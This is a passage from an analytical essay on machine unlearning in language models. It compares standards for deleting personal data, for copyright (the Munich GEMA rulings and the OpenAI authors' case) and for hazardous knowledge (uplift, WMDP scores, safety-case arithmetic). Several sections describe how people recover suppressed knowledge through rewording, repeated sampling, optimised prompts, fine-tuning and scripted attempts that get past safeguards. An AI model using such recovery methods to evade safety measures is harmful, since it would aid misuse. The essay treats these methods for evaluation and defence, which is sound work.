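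Stein distinguished these outputs from ChatGPT's summaries of *New York Times* articles, which the court had earlier found not to be substantially similar to the originals. The summaries took mainly facts from the articles and differed from them in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Because a novelist invents the events as well as the sentences, an amount of rewording that avoids substantial similarity to a news report can be too little for a novel.

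The ruling does not establish that the summary infringes. At that stage Stein had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find that it did, and he left open whether fair use would excuse it. (Fair use is the American defence that permits some copying without permission.)

There is some tension between the decision and CoTaEval, which also covers books. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues gave the model the text of a chapter, asked for a short summary, and counted a better summary as a success. Their example, two sentences about Harry Potter's parents, is much less detailed than the summary Stein considered. But the model uses the same ability to write both, and neither the test nor the ruling sets a limit on how detailed a summary can be.

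In September 2026 both sides asked the court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from the free ones online and haven't hurt sales.

A model trained without Martin's novels would probably still know the plot from reviews and fan sites, so the unlearned model could retell it without any excess leakage. That would show that the unlearning had worked, but not that the retelling was lawful. If copyright protects the details, the retelling resembles the novel no matter where the model learned them. The free summaries matter more to harm, since a reader who wants only the plot can already get it without buying the book.

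### When the model itself is a copy

These disputes are about what a chatbot outputs, but a Munich court has held that a model can infringe copyright through what its parameters contain.

In November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. As Thyagarajan reports in *Law and ChatGPT*, the court found that OpenAI infringed copyright both by letting its models memorise the lyrics and by letting ChatGPT reproduce them. Scharrenberg and Sun explain that memorised lyrics counted as a reproduction even if the model held them only as probabilities. The court also held that the EU exception for text and data mining covers preparing data but not memorising works. The judgment was still under appeal when Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* in August 2026.

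On 31 July 2026 the same chamber ruled for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno, over six musical works. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' newsletter The Freelance, reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some of the original data, but people still regard the file as a copy of the picture or the song.

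If the parameters are a copy, a developer can solve the problem only by removing the content from them. Even if a chatbot withheld a song under every rewording, in every language and after any number of attempts, the developer would still have the copy. The gate described earlier, which recognises a topic and steers the model away from it, leaves the content in the parameters by design, so it would fail this standard even if nothing leaked.

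The Freelance reports that the court found copying because people could get the original works out of the model. A developer trying to prove that a song has been removed could argue the converse, that the model no longer contains a copy if nobody can get the song out by any means. To support that argument, testers would have to switch off every filter and work on the parameters directly. They should also retrain the model briefly on other material, because hidden content sometimes comes back that way.

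Suno denies that its finished model stores any training data, as Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* reports. OpenAI similarly argues in New York that training doesn't store any particular excerpt, and that each excerpt only causes small adjustments to the parameters. That describes the process accurately, but many small adjustments towards the same lyrics can still produce a model that recites them.

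The English High Court took a different view in November 2025, when it rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright in the UK. The Freelance reports that the Munich court directly contradicted the English one on whether a model copies the works it was trained on, and that part of Getty's case failed because the acts took place abroad. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Lawyers from the same firm, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’*, call the idea of memorisation "heavily debated" among copyright experts.

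The technical evidence suggests that whether a model is a copy of a work depends on the work. Scharrenberg and Sun cite research by Cooper and others (2025), who got a Llama model to reproduce entire chapters of a Harry Potter book almost word for word. Other texts in a training set leave hardly any trace. A model can reasonably be called a copy of a book it can recite, but not of everything it was trained on.

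### Rare leaks and unusual prompts

AI companies often reply that their models reproduce protected text only in rare or contrived circumstances. In its New York brief, OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs repeated text from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words.

At that rate, at most 700 in a billion conversations would include repeated text. If each contained 40 words of the same novel, and no two passages overlapped, a reader would need 2,500 such conversations to assemble all 100,000 words, so the chatbot would be an impractical substitute for buying the book. By contrast, a single leak reveals an entire address. Average leakage is therefore a reasonable measure for deciding whether a chatbot replaces a book, though a poor one for deletion requests.

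OpenAI's figure comes from a party to the case and doesn't count summaries. It also describes a product with safeguards against repeating text, so it doesn't measure what the model could produce without them.

A rare leak can be harmless to sales and still be strong evidence of memorisation. Take a passage of 100 tokens (words or word fragments). If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage with probability

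0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

or about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that had never seen the passage might give each token a probability of 0.3. It would then succeed less than once in 10^52 attempts, which in practice means never. One success in 38,000 therefore shows almost conclusively that the passage was in the training data, though not which page it came from.

According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that GEMA's prompts were the main cause of the outputs. GEMA had entered some prompts more than 100 times. Even an unlikely output can appear after that many attempts, so repeated prompting can make a model seem more prone to reproducing copyrighted material than most users would find it.

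Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that the court held that the repetition didn't shift responsibility to the user. The prompts were simple and specified only the lyrics and a musical style, so the melodies must have come from the model. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the outputs didn't have to be exact copies to infringe, because protected musical elements of the originals remained recognisable.

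In judging whether copied text came from the model, what the prompt supplied matters more than how unusual the prompt was. If someone pastes in the first page of *The Tide Clerk* and the model writes out the second, that second page came from the model, even though few readers would do this. If someone pastes in the whole chapter and asks the model to correct the spelling, the model has contributed almost nothing.

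How much a rare leak matters depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that the model stores the work, one successful extraction with any prompt is relevant, and the number of attempts matters little. If the complaint is that the chatbot draws readers away from the book, testers should use the prompts that readers use and measure how much of the book's text the model returns.

EU law may become clearer on who is responsible when a chatbot's answers infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for such answers from its Gemini chatbot, though the court does not have to follow this advice.

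### When the complaint is about training

Many authors object mainly to how OpenAI obtained and used their books. Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the New York case for the writers of 194 works, argues that OpenAI infringed when it downloaded books from the pirate library LibGen, and again when it made further copies to train its models. It also objects to the distribution of copies.

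Each of these acts was complete before any user asked a question. If a developer downloaded *The Tide Clerk* from a pirate site and later removed it from the model so thoroughly that no wording of a question could recover any of it, the download would still have happened. Leakage can help prove that a book was in the training data, but it is not the injury. That proof isn't always needed. According to the authors' motion, OpenAI doesn't dispute that it copied the books and argues only that fair use excuses the copying.

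The authors also claim that AI-generated books are flooding the market and displacing their own. Unlearning would do almost nothing about this. Even a model retrained without Marwood's *The Tide Clerk* could still write other novels about guilty harbour clerks, because it would have learned to write fiction from thousands of other books. OpenAI replies that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by new works that copy nothing. If the authors are right that the law covers this harm, a model with a leakage score of zero could still cause it.

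Both sides rely on the same two 2025 California rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. OpenAI cites them because both judges found that training a model on books was highly "transformative", meaning it used them for a new purpose, which favours fair use. The authors quote the *Bartz* judge, who called pirating books that were for sale "inherently, irredeemably infringing", and the *Kadrey* judge, who warned that such training will often badly undermine the market for the original works. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, a post on the blog chatgptiseatingtheworld, points out that neither case involved any allegedly infringing output. The judges could therefore assess the training without deciding whether any output had copied the books.

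In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a rival database owned by Thomson Reuters (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The court stressed that this was not a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

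Unlearning can still help to prevent further copying. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* explains that the judgment against OpenAI obliges providers to prevent further infringements, which in practice may mean output filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A licence need not change the model. If Marwood's publisher sold the developer a licence that covered outputs, the chatbot could keep reciting the opening of *The Tide Clerk* on request.

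## Hazardous knowledge: when partial recovery helps a determined person

Developers unlearn hazardous knowledge to limit what people can do with a model, so it hardly matters which document the knowledge came from or whether the model repeats its wording. Copyright depends on permission, so a publisher can license a chatbot to recite a novel, but no licence would make it safe for a chatbot to teach a stranger to grow a dangerous pathogen.

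The relevant measure is uplift: how much a model raises a person's chance of causing serious harm beyond what other sources already allow.

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Excess leakage compares the unlearned model with a retrained model. Uplift compares a person who has the model with the same person using libraries, search engines and other tools, so a model can score high on one measure and low on the other. If the forget set includes a virology paper and the unlearned model still names the agency that funded it, the answer may be pure excess leakage but gives no uplift. A model retrained without the paper might work out its procedure from ordinary biology. That model's excess leakage is zero by definition, but it could still help someone do harm. Bogen and colleagues give "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as an example of general know-how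 that a model learns from many sources and a developer can't remove by deleting particular documents.

### How developers define the risk

OpenAI has used "novice uplift" to describe the worry that a model could let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). Its *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against the tools available in 2021. According to the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at this level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

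In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it, after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who number perhaps a few hundred, to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable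 to those of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised this second threshold in May to match the threat more closely.

At both thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that this recommendation is for the whole industry, and that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it unconditionally. Anthropic does commit to keeping its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. Unlearning is not on the policy's list of these protections.

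These thresholds specify who could achieve what, and none sets a maximum leakage rate. They also use fixed baselines. OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's threshold on new weapons is the best AI models of 2023. If developers could compare their models with whatever is available today, each could point to a rival's model and conclude that its own adds nothing, even if the models had together raised the risk a great deal.

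### Why rewording is the least a determined person will try

Someone who wants to build a weapon may spend months questioning a model, whereas someone who wants Nora Velt's address may spend an evening. Rewording a question takes no skill and almost no time, and the person chooses the wording, so a tester can't list every version in advance. Retrying is also easy, so even a rare leak may eventually appear.

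If a model fails a paraphrase test, the developer can't claim that unlearning alone keeps anyone from getting the knowledge. Passing shows only that the model didn't reveal it in response to the wordings tested. A realistic test gives testers the same freedom as an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which paid testers may paraphrase a request, split it into parts or add anything they like to it, and succeed if they get the information.

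A model's results on ordinary questions may not predict its results under deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 unlearning methods on the biosecurity part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test for hazardous knowledge. They also tested prompts optimised by computer to defeat the unlearning. Resistance varied widely even among the three methods that train a model to decline questions or answer like someone who lacks the knowledge. ELM had almost no resistance to the optimised prompts, while IDK+AP's results hardly changed. The comparison relies on multiple-choice accuracy, which an optimised prompt can raise by supplying the answers itself, as Feng and colleagues showed earlier.

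Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, further training can restore suppressed knowledge, and that no known method definitively prevents people from training the model for harmful purposes.

### Ten steps, or one missing step

A persistent person will probably recover something, but a dangerous task usually needs more than one correct answer. Take a task with ten steps, all of which must be right. If the model gives each step correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

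0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If a person needs a model to supply all ten steps of a procedure, and it gets each step right 50% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. The model would look like a clear failure on a leakage test, but it would almost never give this person a complete set of correct instructions.

The result depends heavily on how many of the steps the person lacks. The table gives the chance of getting every missing step right.

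| Steps the person lacks | 90% correct per step | 50% correct per step | 10% correct per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

If an unlearned model gets each step right half the time, someone who already knows nine steps is about 500 times as likely to end up with complete instructions as someone who knows none. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a similar case, in which a team already has money and trained scientists and lacks only a rare kind of expertise. A leakage rate low enough to protect well against novices may barely slow such a team.

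The table also assumes that the person takes one answer per step and can't tell whether it is right. If they can check each answer immediately, they only have to keep asking. At 50% per attempt, each step takes two attempts on average, so all ten take about 20. At 10%, the whole task takes about 100 attempts, even though a single pass would succeed once in ten billion tries. (Retrying helps only if the leak varies from attempt to attempt. If the 50% means that the model always gives five of the steps and never the other five, the person has to find those five elsewhere.)

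If the person can check only the finished result, they have to get all ten steps right in the same try. With a 50% chance of getting each step right, that would take 1,024 complete tries on average, or about 39 years at two weeks per try.

Real tasks fall between these cases. A programmer can often run a piece of code and see within seconds whether it works. A laboratory procedure may take weeks and then fail without showing which step was wrong. The same leakage rate may therefore be more useful to someone attempting a cyberattack than to someone working with a pathogen. People can also check answers indirectly by asking many times and keeping the most common answer, as someone could do for Velt's street. This works if the wrong answers vary, but fails if the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

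How an unlearned model fails also matters. If it refuses or produces gibberish, the person knows at once that the attempt failed and can ask again. A plausible false answer may waste weeks of their work. A model that guesses convincingly could therefore be better at preventing misuse than one that fails obviously, but it would also mislead students and doctors who ask about the same subject for good reasons.

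### What a WMDP score shows

Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 58% therefore corresponds to knowing about 44% of the answers, and a score of 30% to knowing about 7%.

Developers often treat 25% as the target, but some of the questions test harmless knowledge. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them not to be dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another how to compress files. A well-targeted method should leave this knowledge alone. Their model scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

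(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The sensible floor is therefore about 30%. It could be as high as 37%, because the harmless questions tend to be easy and the model may know the answers to all 20. Easley and Farquhar's own method reached 37%. A method that reached 25% would probably have removed some harmless knowledge too.

With a sample of 128 questions, the share of harmless questions in the whole cybersecurity set could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%. Other readers might also judge some questions differently, and the share could be different for the biology and chemistry questions.

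A multiple-choice score near chance is also ambiguous, because a model can fail a question for several reasons. Fan and colleagues also asked their unlearned models to write out answers, and used a separate language model to check whether each reply implied the correct one. On multiple choice, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27%, which is close to guessing. The table also shows how these and other models did on written answers.

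| | Written answers that gave the correct content |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% |
| NPO | 2% |
| RMU | 16% |
| DPO (trained to prefer a refusal) | 24% |
| ELM | 38% |

The RMU model could hardly pick the right letter on multiple-choice questions, but about 16% of its written answers contained the right content, so the multiple-choice test had overstated how much RMU removed. Fan and colleagues had no model retrained without the hazardous material for comparison, so some of that 16% may be harmless knowledge or lucky guesses.

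NPO seems far better on this measure, but the model it produced had partly lost the ability to write. In one example, the model repeated a meaningless string instead of answering. It scored 46% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 60% for RMU. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters together, while RMU had mainly changed their order. The two methods therefore damaged the model in quite different ways, even where their multiple-choice results were similar.

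Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* why slight damage is enough to make a model fail a multiple-choice test. The damage only has to change how the model ranks a few candidate letters, so the model can fail every question while its internal states still contain the answers. This concerns mainly developers who publish their models' parameters, because someone who can only type questions has no access to those states.

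A multiple-choice test resembles one real situation, in which someone has found four conflicting instructions and needs the model only to pick the right one. Accuracy well above chance is direct evidence that the model could help that person, even if it can't write out the answer unaided.

WMDP is still a weak measure of uplift because it tests knowledge near the dangerous kind, one question at a time, while a real task requires a person to combine many answers and act on them. If a model scores low on both multiple-choice and written answers but otherwise works normally, that is good evidence that it has become less useful to an attacker who can only ask it questions. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give people a harmless stand-in task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' success rates.

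### Turning effort into expected harm

A developer who finds that a model still leaks some hazardous knowledge could try to show that the leak is too small, or the knowledge too slow to extract, to matter. Clymer and colleagues describe how such an argument might work as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Their hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant online and protects it with refusal training, classifiers, account bans and rapid repairs. The developer wants to stop people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

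Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get the information, and the developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. These results show how much effort it takes to get a given amount of help.

The developer then estimates

expected harm per year = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

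The average accounts for how long people persist, since many give up early. The developer makes the estimate for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, and the difference is the assistant's uplift. The calculation treats safeguards as a delay of E weeks, so a person has the same chance of success after t + E weeks with the protected assistant as after t weeks with an unprotected one.

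To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Of these, 60 give up after 4 weeks, 30 after 12 weeks and 10 after 30 weeks. The table gives each person's chance of success.

| | 4 weeks (60 people) | 12 weeks (30 people) | 30 weeks (10 people) | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.013 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.22 |
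| Protected assistant | 0 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.045 |

People who persist for 12 weeks with the protected assistant lose eight weeks to the safeguards, so they do only as well as someone with four weeks and an unprotected assistant. Those who persist for 30 weeks lose 18. Expected successes fall from one every 4.5 years to one every 22 years. Without any assistant there would be one every 77 years, so the protected assistant still provides uplift. Whether that is tolerable depends on the damage each success would do and on the limit the developer has set.

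Clymer and colleagues mention unlearning only as another possible safeguard, and note that researchers have found current methods fragile. But the same calculation can convert a leakage rate into a delay. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers, can recognise a correct one, and takes one minute per attempt. If 2% of attempts succeed, each answer takes 50 minutes on average, and all 100 take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. To delay the novice by eight weeks, as the safeguards do in the 12-week column, the leakage rate would have to be about 0.5%.

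The delay could be much shorter. A script can make hundreds of attempts in a minute unless the company limits or bans accounts, and a wording that works for one question may work for the other 99. At a 0.5% success rate, someone who needs only one answer would get it in 200 minutes on average.

### Do the premises hold?

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. For example, their testers may submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and learn how good each one was. A real attacker would get no such feedback and would lose time acting on wrong answers. The test therefore probably overstates how quickly a novice would make progress.

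Other assumptions are harder to make cautious. The calculation assumes that the assistant only speeds people up. That may be reasonable for a novice following a known route. But a team that lacks a rare kind of expertise might never succeed without the assistant, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers such teams. Clymer and colleagues leave them out by considering only novices acting alone.

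Clymer and colleagues also assume that people ask a protected assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would an unprotected one. A sensible attacker would look up the easy parts elsewhere and try to evade the safeguards only for the answers that are hard to find. They acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, as with the person who is missing one step.

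Another assumption is that attempts are independent. If one person finds a wording that works and posts it online, everyone's chances rise together. The hypothetical developer deals with this by testing continuously and correcting any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to pass the limit, which left enough time for a correction. That result depends on the example settings and assumes that the harm takes weeks or months to prepare. The approach also works only if the developer can repair or withdraw the assistant, which nobody can do once outsiders have copies of the parameters.

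Finally, most of the inputs are expert judgments. Expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so if experts underestimate that number tenfold, they underestimate the harm tenfold too. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that piling up cautious assumptions can produce false alarms. Similarly, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases for training its most advanced models as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

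The approach is most convincing when the attacker is a novice who needs many answers from a service the developer controls. Even where its numbers are weak, it requires the developer to state who the attacker is, how many answers that person needs and how long each one takes, none of which a leakage rate alone includes.

### If the facts are already public

Uplift counts only the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere, so it already accounts for the common objection to unlearning hazardous knowledge that anyone can find the facts in libraries or online. If a person can find an answer in a minute with a search engine, getting it from a model adds almost nothing, and a developer who removes it mainly inconveniences students. Testers can check this by timing people as they look for the same answers without the model.

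Even if every piece is public somewhere, a novice may not be able to find them all, put them in order and notice which sources are wrong. A model that does this work saves time, which can determine whether anyone finishes. Suppose a task takes 40 weeks with public sources and 10 with a model, and half of the people still trying give up every four weeks. About 0.1% of those who start would finish using public sources, compared with 18% using the model. That is about 180 times as many people, even though the model revealed no secret.

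Public information also limits what unlearning can achieve, because a user can include it in the prompt. A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject may still be able to explain the difficult parts of a document about it and answer questions, as it would with any unfamiliar text. A reference model retrained without the hazardous data could do the same, so this help would not count as excess leakage, but it could still provide uplift.

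Some unlearning methods may make it harder for a model to use a document supplied in the prompt. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of forget-set text, so it might also disrupt how the model processes a similar document. Ordinary rewording tests can't detect this because they contain only questions. A tester could check safely by making a model unlearn a harmless subject, then giving it a text on that subject and asking about it.

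Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs can't control what people later do with the answers they get. A developer worried about users putting documents in their prompts therefore needs safeguards that examine the whole conversation or restrict access, such as the classifiers and account bans in Clymer and colleagues' example. Unlearning can still hinder people who don't know which document to look for or can't tell a correct one from a wrong one.

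## One standard for every aim, or one for each

A developer may have to make the same chatbot unlearn Nora Velt's address, Ilse Marwood's novel and a procedure for growing a pathogen. The developer could apply one standard to all three and count any correct answer to a reworded question as a failure, or set a separate standard for each based on the harm a leak would do.

### The argument for one standard

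Ye and colleagues argue that unlearning should be "form-independent", which means it should hold whatever form a question takes. Their position suggests a short argument for a single standard:

1. A reworded question asks for the same thing as the original.
2. If the model gives the answer, it still has the knowledge.
3. Unlearning means that the model no longer has the knowledge.

If all this is true, a correct answer to a reworded question shows that unlearning has failed, whether the answer is a person's address or a recipe for poison.

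Rewording a question rarely changes which fact it asks for. "Where does Nora Velt live?" and "Where should I send flowers for Nora Velt?" have the same answer. But rewording a request about a novel can change what a good answer contains. A good answer to "Recite the opening of *The Tide Clerk*" consists of Marwood's sentences, while "Tell me how *The Tide Clerk* opens" can be answered with only the events, which copyright protects much less firmly.

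The claim that a correct answer reveals retained knowledge is weaker. A retrained model also gives some correct answers, and so do models asked to complete text they have never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall could be due to the text being predictable. With 50 tokens to complete, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

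Cooper and colleagues also tried a method that searches for a short prompt that will make a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and just as well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

An unlearned model that answers a reworded question has kept something if it gives the answer more often than a model that never had the information. But the choice of comparison depends on the aim. For a deletion request, the comparison is with a model retrained without the person's data, while for hazardous knowledge it is with a person working without the model.

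A model can also retain knowledge that nobody could extract in practice. By comparing *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, Cooper and colleagues estimated that a large Llama model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the lowest probability that still counted as memorised, extracting one passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Passages this hard to extract may matter to a publisher who claims that the model contains a copy of the book, but they give no reason to worry about losing readers.

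The remaining argument rests on the definition of unlearning. Ye and colleagues themselves define it as changing a model to "eliminate or suppress" knowledge, and a model that suppresses knowledge may still have it. Even if only elimination counted, the argument would show that unlearning was incomplete in all three cases, but not that the failures were equally serious.

The paper's main argument for form-independence is that malicious users can reword a question endlessly. This argument fits hazardous knowledge best, but the experiments test facts about 200 famous people, and the attacker in them asks only simple questions in ordinary language. The results are good evidence that current methods are fragile, but they give little reason to demand the same resistance to rewording for the plot of a novel.

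### Why not always choose the strictest standard?

A developer who doesn't know who will query the model, or why, might prefer to make all unlearned content equally hard to recover. If that had no drawbacks, separate standards would hardly matter.

Protection against hazardous questions often makes a model less accurate on harmless ones. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on general subjects and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget set. The right answer was still there, and an ordinary model did slightly better than before, but a model unlearned with RMU lost 28% of its accuracy.

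The trade-off between preventing leaks and keeping other knowledge may not be permanent. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran repeated-sampling tests on a small model, using invented authors. A method called PMC leaked in only 1% of single answers, but the model's score on the authors it should remember fell from 0.37 to 0.24. Their own method, RULE, which adds the model's leaked answers to the forget set and repeats the unlearning, leaked in 0.1% of single answers and scored 0.40 on the remembered authors. Results from such a test may not carry over to a subject like virology, where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap.

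Very robust removal methods also carry a political risk. Fan and colleagues warn that someone could misuse them to suppress legitimate information. A politician's request to erase a true news report, for example, would not justify making the report unrecoverable however a question is worded. A developer therefore has to ask whether a request is legitimate before deciding how thoroughly to remove the information.

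### The argument for separate standards

A standard is meant to prevent harm, and the three aims differ in what must be recovered for harm to occur, who is likely to ask, how often they will try and how serious one success would be. Bogen and colleagues conclude that evaluating an unlearning method for a particular domain "is a specific task". They add that perfect guarantees may be an unnecessary burden under laws that require only reasonable efforts.

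A threat model makes these differences explicit. Thaker and colleagues suggest that it should cover what a person can enter, which may be ordinary questions, the most revealing questions in normal language, or arbitrary strings. It should also cover whether the person can download the parameters and train the model further. If they can only use an online service, it matters how many questions the service allows, whether it gives the same answer each time, and whether it returns the probability of each word. The person may also have kept a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

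Velt's former partner would type normal questions into a chatbot for an evening. Most readers of *The Tide Clerk* would ask once or twice, although a publisher's lawyer gathering evidence might paste in the first page and try hundreds of times. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might spend months trying any string that could work, and would download the model's parameters if they were public. If the developer had published an earlier version of the model, anyone who kept a copy would still have all three kinds of information, and comparing it with the new version might reveal what the developer had removed.

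All of these threat models should include rewording. Thaker and colleagues observe that restricting access to a model's parameters may be more realistic than restricting what people ask. A developer can therefore defend a limit on attempts or access, but not the assumption that everyone will use the original wording.

The number of attempts can change which method is better. When Reisizadeh and colleagues took one answer per question, LoUK leaked 4.9% of the time and BLUR-NPO 10.9%. With 128 answers, LoUK leaked 60% of the time and BLUR-NPO 55%. LoUK would therefore be the better choice against a casual reader, but not against a persistent former partner.

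How unlearning methods rank also depends on which aims the score includes. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison of methods on TOFU in which gradient difference suppressed the forget set strongly but did badly on privacy because the model no longer resembled a retrained one. Leaving privacy out of the combined score moved it ahead of the other methods. A developer removing a person's data and one removing a dangerous skill could reasonably choose different methods from the same results.

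In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use such differences to set a minimum depth of forgetting for each kind of content. For copyrighted text, they accept suppression, because the person looking for copies can usually access only the chatbot. For personal data, they require a change to the model's internal representations, because an attacker may know the model's design and retrain it briefly. For hazardous knowledge, they require "true forgetting", which they define as matching a model retrained without the forget set.

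Ren and colleagues suggested the reverse ranking, in which data protection may need strong removal but suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Neither ranking fits every case, so describing the harm is more useful than specifying how deeply a model must forget. A Munich court treated a model's stored parameters as a copy, so suppression would not be enough under that ruling. And a model that matches its retrained reference could still work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary biology.

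### A 2% leak in four cases

Suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer to 2% of reworded questions in each of four cases. In the table, every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, people can only type questions, and they recognise a right answer. The numbers of attempts and the reference figures are invented for illustration.

| | Who asks, and how often | Chance of at least one right answer | Reference, with the same number of attempts | Verdict |
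|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velt's address | Former partner, 200 times | 98% | Retrained model: 4%, by guessing among 5,000 homes | Fail |
| A page of *The Tide Clerk*, word for word | Reader, 3 times | 6% | Retrained model: practically zero | Fail, though it hardly replaces the book |
| One fact from its plot | Student, 3 times | 6% | Retrained model: 66%, from reviews | Pass, but the model may have forgotten too much |
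| One step of a dangerous procedure | Trained team that lacks only this step, 1,000 times | Over 99.9% | The team without the model: 5% | Fail |

The address and the dangerous step fail because a single correct answer causes most of the harm, and the person asking will keep trying. The page fails because the model is still copying protected text. But a reader would need about 17,000 attempts to collect the whole book, so the publisher would lose few sales.

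A low score on plot questions may be a fault, because copyright gave the developer no reason to remove plot facts. The retrained model, whose training data included reviews, answers 30% of these questions in a single attempt, while the unlearned model answers 2%. Counting every correct answer as a failure would push the unlearned model's score even further below the retrained model's.

However, doing no worse than the retrained reference doesn't excuse a copy, as with the retelling of Martin's novel. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were personal photographs that included him.

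The last verdict depends on the team. At the same 2%, a novice who lacked ten steps and could test only the finished result would almost never succeed. Whoever the team is, the leak would be acceptable if anyone could quickly find the step elsewhere.

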